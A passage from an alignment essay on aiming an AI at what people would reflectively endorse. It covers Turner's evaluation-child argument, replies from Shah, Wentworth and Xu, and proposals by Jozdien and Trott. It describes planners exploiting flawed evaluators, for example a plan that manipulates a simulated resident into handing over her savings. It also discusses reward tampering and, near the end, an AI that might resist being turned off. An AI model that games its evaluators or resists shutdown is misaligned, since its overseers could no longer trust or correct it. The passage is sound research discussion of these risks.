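After a trial, the AI closes the street in 58 per cent of cases, rightly in 54 per cent and wrongly in 4 per cent, which gives 0.54 − 0.04 = 0.50 before subtracting the cost of the trial. On the inquiry reading, the campaign adds nothing, because it changes the residents but not what they would have concluded starting from their current views.

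An AI trying hard to learn what residents would conclude might read their letters or experiment on their children, so the target has to cover how the AI learns as well as what it builds. Once the AI has an estimate of their conclusions, it still searches for plans that score well on that estimate, which is another representation inside the model. If the search exploits errors in the estimate, the inquiry reading amounts to the classifier reading.

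### Turner's argument against optimising evaluations

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that nobody should build an agent whose goal is to get its plans evaluated highly. He imagines a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. In one version, she makes him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, and Turner calls this boy evaluation-child. In the other, she makes him care about working hard and behaving well, and Turner calls him value-child.

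Value-child and evaluation-child act alike while the mother is cleverer than her son. Then evaluation-child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that his model of her gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym. He starts working a little less and spending more time there. Once he is far cleverer than she is, he discovers that a string of scribbles on an unused blackboard makes his model of her return a rating of ten million, when good behaviour gets eight or nine. Value-child keeps working because he has no reason to look for such scribbles.

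Evaluation-child consults only his model of his mother, so she never has to see the blackboard. Turner applies the argument to indirect normativity, where the AI's goal is a high rating from an idealised judge, including a superintelligent simulation of CEV. He is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against a planner of equal intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident that this holds even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter.

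The underlying problem is the optimiser's curse. Anyone who picks the highest-rated of many options tends to pick one that the ratings overestimate, and the effect grows with the number of options. Suppose that one plan in 100,000 is worthless but gets a higher rating than any good plan. An AI that considers ten random plans has a 0.01 per cent chance of finding such a plan, while one that considers a million has a 99.995 per cent chance, and either AI will choose such a plan if it finds one. The usual statistical remedy is to distrust very high ratings, but that requires estimating how large the errors are likely to be, and a wide search will find plans for which that estimate is wrong.

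Turner also thinks the arrangement is wasteful because one part of the system looks for flaws in the evaluator while another works to remove them. In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, he argues that values normally guide a search rather than being what it maximises. An agent that values learning would avoid thoughts that would lead it to overrate a plan, because being misled would mean learning less. Its values therefore don't have to be robust to its own planning.

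This argument is a bigger problem for reflective endorsement than for a fixed value concept such as flourishing. Flourishing is distinct from anyone's evaluation of it, so an AI could in principle care about flourishing itself. Endorsement is already an evaluation, which makes an AI aimed at it look like evaluation-child by definition. But people can care about someone's verdict without trying to game it. An executor who wants to honour a dead woman's wishes reads her letters and talks to her friends. If he thought of a scheme that she would have approved only because the wording would have confused her, he would not count it as honouring her wishes. Retargeting would have to produce an AI like the executor, and connecting a search to a classifier's output doesn't do that.

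### Replies to Turner

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepts that planners will exploit flawed evaluators but asks why value-child is any safer. The mother might have instilled a slightly different value, such as a love of challenging things that require hard work. Her son would then use all his intelligence to pursue that mistaken value, enrolling in harder and harder courses and getting worse and worse marks. Another critic imagines an AI that learned to value both diamonds and "liemonds", a worthless lookalike. It fills the universe with liemonds because doing so satisfies its values.

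Shah adds that an evaluator only has to be good enough that this particular planner can't exploit its mistakes. It could inspect the reasoning that led to a plan as well as the plan itself, and reject any plan that would make the planner much cleverer without also improving the evaluator. Turner replies that small errors matter less in values than in evaluations. People love their mothers in many slightly different ways, and all of them count as love, whereas a single huge overestimate among all possible plans is enough to ruin the choice. This seems right for small differences in emphasis, but some errors in values are large, as the liemonds show.

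Some tasks may also leave no alternative to search. A comment under *some of my disagreements with list of lethalities* points out that an AI sometimes can neither copy existing behaviour nor learn by playing against itself many times, so it has to plan using a learned estimate of how good the results will be. Planning a town's next fifty years is such a task, because nobody has lived through those years or can replay them.

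Turner makes an exception for one form of indirect normativity. An AI could work out which program its designers would recommend if humanity were altruistic and superintelligent, run that program, and shut itself off. One commenter objected that this can't be safer than asking the same idealised people to rate plans, because they could give that program the top rating and everything else zero. Turner tentatively answered that these people might be unable to tell whether a submitted plan would run the program they had in mind.

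Under the exception, the assistant asks a simulated Ruth what it should do, so she weighs her own ideas. If it instead asked her to rate a message, she might be looking at the one message in a million that has the strangest effect on her. Asking for recommendations therefore protects the inquiry reading from much of Turner's argument. But it also limits the answer to what Ruth could think of, and the town wanted an AI because it hoped for plans that no resident would have come up with.

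### Fixing the person before the AI acts

A simpler protection is to fix whose verdict counts, and from which moment, before the AI does anything. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) describes a comparable principle. If an agent judges possible futures by its current reward function, it gains nothing by altering that function, because the current function doesn't score a future higher for the change. Similarly, an assistant that goes by the verdict of Ruth as she was on Monday gains nothing by trying to influence her on Tuesday.

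Engineers can fix the person, the moment and the process in advance, but the search chooses the plan being judged. Even if evaluation-child's model of his mother were fixed as she was on his first day at school, the scribbles would still work on it. A three-hundred-page plan for Ruth, read only by a simulation of her, might be arranged so that the simulated Ruth grows fond of a cousin in the early chapters and barely notices, near the end, that she has agreed to lend him her savings.

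Giving the judges more time may not be enough. Turner considers a group of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years assessing each plan, and expects that some plan exists that would confuse all of them into stopping early and giving it an enormous score. A commenter answered that he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his AI helpers, and would return an error instead of reading the plan if he still felt unsafe. This helps because a plan can't confuse judges who refuse to read it. It protects them from plans they have reason to suspect, but a plan that looks ordinary could still confuse them.

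Fixing the moment also doesn't correct mistakes in the model's forecast of the verdict. In Byrnes's example, someone who thinks the moon is wonderful hears that a villain plans to blow it up. That person wouldn't arrange to believe that the moon is a paper circle taped to the ceiling, because they judge that option by their current values, and they value the real moon, which would still be gone. A reader replied that a person who knows the moon only as a white circle in the sky might well be satisfied with the paper. Similarly, an AI whose concept of Ruth's endorsement amounts to a few typical signs of it might well be satisfied with those signs alone, whichever day the engineers choose.

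### Low-fidelity pointers

The alignment writer Jozdien argues that a model learns each concept only as precisely as its training requires. A model can therefore have a concept, even a natural one, that is too imprecise to serve as a goal.

He illustrates this with an eighteenth-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls in order to decide whether to eat meat. A modern reader who wants to help could explain at length that souls are not what the altruist really cares about, and that better questions concern suffering and moral status. The altruist would probably walk off. The reader could instead answer "yes" or "no" based on what the altruist was trying to find out, and correct the concept gradually if the altruist asked for more.

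Suppose the altruist could build an AI and set its goal to protecting creatures with souls. At first it might do well, since everyone around him agrees that people have souls and stones don't. As the AI learns more, the goal could come to cover every creature that feels pain, or only creatures that can reason, or nothing at all, if the AI concludes that souls don't exist. All of these fit the cases that formed the concept. Jozdien expects retargeting to have the same problem. The edited model would behave well for a while, but as it learned new concepts related to its target, the pointer could generalise in several ways. Even if engineers had a perfect definition of the target, they could only point the search at the model's own version of it, because retargeting doesn't improve what the model knows.

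He suggests fixing this by making retargeting part of training, for instance through the reward, so that the model keeps refining the concept as it grows more capable. This requires a good specification from the start, because if the reward tracks a weak proxy, training will refine the proxy instead.

A procedural target would have served the altruist better. If he had asked the AI to treat animals as he would want after learning all he could about them, the goal would still have made sense after the discovery that souls explain nothing. The AI could have told an idealised version of him about nerves and pain and asked how that version would want animals treated.

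However, the procedural target is also made of concepts, and these can become unclear too. "He", "learning" and "want" are clear enough when a man reads books for a year. They are less clear if the AI could run a thousand copies of him, write new beliefs directly into his brain, or remove the boredom that would normally end an argument. The model would have learned very little in training about whether any of these counts as learning. So a procedural target works well when the model's understanding of animals changes, but much less well when its understanding of minds does. Engineers could reduce this problem by specifying an ordinary process, such as a year of reading and conversation with no copying or editing, but that would also exclude any better forms of reflection people might later invent.

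### The cost of asking

Mundane reflection is slow. A search that gives each of a million candidate plans an hour of simulated deliberation needs a million hours, or about 114 years. Giving each plan the year that Ruth's process requires would take a million years. Computers could run the simulations faster than real time or in parallel, but the AI would still have to do all that computation, and a million plans is not many for a problem as large as a town.

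The obvious way to save time is to have the search use a fast approximation trained on a sample of full deliberations. It might take a thousandth of a second per plan, so a million plans would take about 17 minutes. But the approximation is a stored scoring rule that reflects the values expressed in past deliberations, and it doesn't change during the search in response to anything a resident might learn or say. The AI is then again pursuing something close to a fixed value concept, with errors that a wide search finds and exploits.

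Screening would restore some of the deliberation. The approximation could pick the best hundred plans, and full deliberation could choose among those in a hundred hours. If one plan in 100,000 gets an undeserved top score from the approximation, about ten of the hundred would be bad, and deliberation could reject them. But if the rate is one in 1,000, about 1,000 bad plans would get top scores and could fill all hundred places, leaving no good plan to choose. Screening therefore works only if the approximation is fairly good at the extremes, where it has the fewest training examples.

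An inquiring AI could also use its deliberation on questions instead of plans. The idealised residents might spend a hundred hours on how to weigh quiet streets against trade, or what they owe to people who will live in the town later. The AI could then apply their answers to all the candidate plans. Those answers stay fixed during any one search, as a fixed value concept would, but they come from the residents' reflection, and the AI can return to that reflection when a promising plan raises a question that nobody has considered.

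### Whether a search depends on shortcuts for its goal

A planner has to find good plans as well as score them quickly. Almost all random plans for a town are useless, so a competent planner needs shortcuts that show which half-formed ideas deserve more work. In the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Shah doubts that a model's shortcuts would still work after engineers changed its goal. A model that can perform only 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then the result depends mostly on which plans it thought of. If its shortcuts produce plans suited to the old goal, the model will only be choosing the best of a bad set for the new one.

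Wentworth replies that a general search can make new shortcuts by dropping constraints. A person solving a maze can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide to which turnings are promising. This works for any two points in the maze, so the shortcut depends more on the surroundings than on the goal. *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) gives his reasons for expecting trained systems to search this way.

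People are his other example. Within a couple of years, a colleague of his built a prototype office, found housing for thirteen people at two days' notice and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas, though no one had trained him separately for each task. Shah asked whether engineers who could read and edit an adult's brain could easily retarget that person's search, and he expected that they couldn't. Wentworth expected that they basically could, though the result would be very unlike a normal human, because most people spend most of their time acting on habit. Shah eventually agreed that a model might contain a search like the one Wentworth describes, but he still expects habits tuned to the training domain to account for most of what the model does.

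Mark Xu, another participant, argues for specialised shortcuts using the example of Stockfish, a leading chess program. Its search is retargetable in principle. But if its goal were to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has, its skill at judging who is winning would no longer guide the search, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Xu compares the advantage of specialised methods to the gap between good and random sorting. Shuffling ten cards until they are in order takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while the quicksort algorithm needs about 24 comparisons.

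Both sides have a point about the town's AI. Its knowledge of drains, budgets and builders would help with any goal, but it would not be comparably skilled at telling whether a half-finished plan is heading towards something the residents would endorse. Dropping constraints helps less here than in a maze. The AI could ask what residents would want if they had unlimited money, but answering that would also take a deliberation. Xu says similarly that an AI with the concept of human values still needs a lot of work before it can estimate how each action affects them in the long run. Reflective endorsement is harder still, because each training example takes an hour or a year of deliberation.

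Whether this matters depends on competition. Xu thinks the handicap could be as large as that of using an older generation of machine-learning methods against a team with the current one. Another participant expects less competition and hopes that engineers with such good tools would retarget all the important AIs, which would then pursue human values inefficiently but well enough. A third suggests that engineers who could read a search's goal but not change it efficiently could restart training and steer it towards a better goal, so that the AI develops the right shortcuts along with the goal.

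### Rival targets

These drawbacks make simpler targets attractive. Instruction-following requires the AI to work out what somebody means by a request, which is much easier than working out what they would want across all possible futures. A user can often see quickly whether the AI did what she asked, which helps in both training and use. Instruction-following also leaves the big decisions with people, and customers want to buy AIs that do it. At its best, a town's instruction-following AI would draw up the drainage scheme it was asked for and stop. Instruction-following is a weaker target for a planner left to run for fifty years, because it doesn't determine what the planner should do when the instructions run out.

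User intention goes a little further. When Ruth says "my family", the assistant should realise that she doesn't mean her grandmother. Wentworth guesses that a model could express this target more easily than human values. It also has a large practical advantage over reflective endorsement, because Ruth's intention exists tonight, so the assistant can ask her about it and compare her answer with its forecast. If the target is what she meant when she spoke, the assistant also has no reason to change her mind afterwards. But it will carry out her intention even if she would regret it within a week.

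The best argument for corrigibility is that every other target will contain mistakes. Engineers may misidentify a concept, the concept may generalise badly, or a crude approximation may fail at the extremes. An AI that accepts correction lets people find such mistakes and redirect the search. This is close to the graceful failure Wentworth says a target ought to have, and it makes corrigibility a plausible goal for an AI meant to help people build a safer one later. But corrigibility doesn't specify which future is good, and it would need a workable line between advising people and manipulating them, which Byrnes doubts the concept can supply.

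Reflective endorsement is worth the extra difficulty when people's present instructions and intentions are a poor guide and later correction would come too late. A town that drains its meadows, for example, can't restore them by giving a new instruction. Even an AI whose only goal was to follow the residents' instructions could forecast their regret and warn them before they decided. It would need a forecast for only one plan rather than a million, and no search would have selected that plan for scoring well on the forecast.

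### Stating the goal in ordinary language

If a model already understands reflective endorsement, perhaps engineers can ask for it without having to find the concept. In the forum post *Alignment*, Trott suggests giving a very good language model the goal of doing what a chosen person, "having considered this carefully for a while, would have wanted". The goal refers to that person as they were before the superintelligence existed. Trott thinks alignment is difficult because people try to control something that can manipulate them. His wording avoids this problem because nothing the AI does now can change what that earlier person would have wanted. He also expects the AI to understand the sentence better as it grows more capable, whereas a goal built from rewards might break.

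This proposal uses the model's whole understanding of language instead of one pattern that a probe happened to find. Ordinary grammar also favours the inquiry reading, because "would have wanted" refers to something the AI must find out. The approach would also take less work, since one prompt could replace the search for a concept, the editing and much of the specification.

The main objection is that a model can understand a sentence without pursuing what it asks for. One reader points out that a model trained only on internet text predicts what would follow the prompt on the internet. If the prompt is the title "Notes From a Prompt Factory", the likely continuation is fiction, and a better model would be more certain of that. The model can give a proof that there are infinitely many primes because the internet is full of correct ones. It would probably produce something fictional or wrong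 if asked for blueprints of a working fusion power plant, since that is all anyone has written. A description of what Ruth would want from a superintelligence after careful thought is more like the blueprints than the proof.

Another reader tells Trott that he has reinvented CEV for one person. That would settle which goal to aim at, but engineers would still have to make sure that the AI pursued it and was good at working out the answer. Further training can make a model follow prompts much more reliably than the text-predictor in the objection. Shah agrees that people will be able to retarget near-future systems by changing the prompt, but he distinguishes this from replacing an explicit goal inside a model. If prompts still worked on a superintelligence, he would conclude that serious misalignment had never arisen. On that view, Trott's method works best when there is no serious misalignment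 to fix.

The words "for a while" matter because long reflection may have no single endpoint, a familiar worry that Trott's readers raise. One of them suggests stopping early. He compares the problem to a valley that looks smooth from a distance but has many hollows in its floor. A thinker twice as clever as a human, with ten times as much time and information, would head down into the valley from almost any starting point, but with unlimited resources it could end up in any of the hollows. Moderate reflection would therefore make a better-defined goal than ideal reflection, and would take less computation to simulate.

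Trott acknowledges that his AI might resist if someone tried to turn it off, depending on whether it thought that person would have wanted it to.
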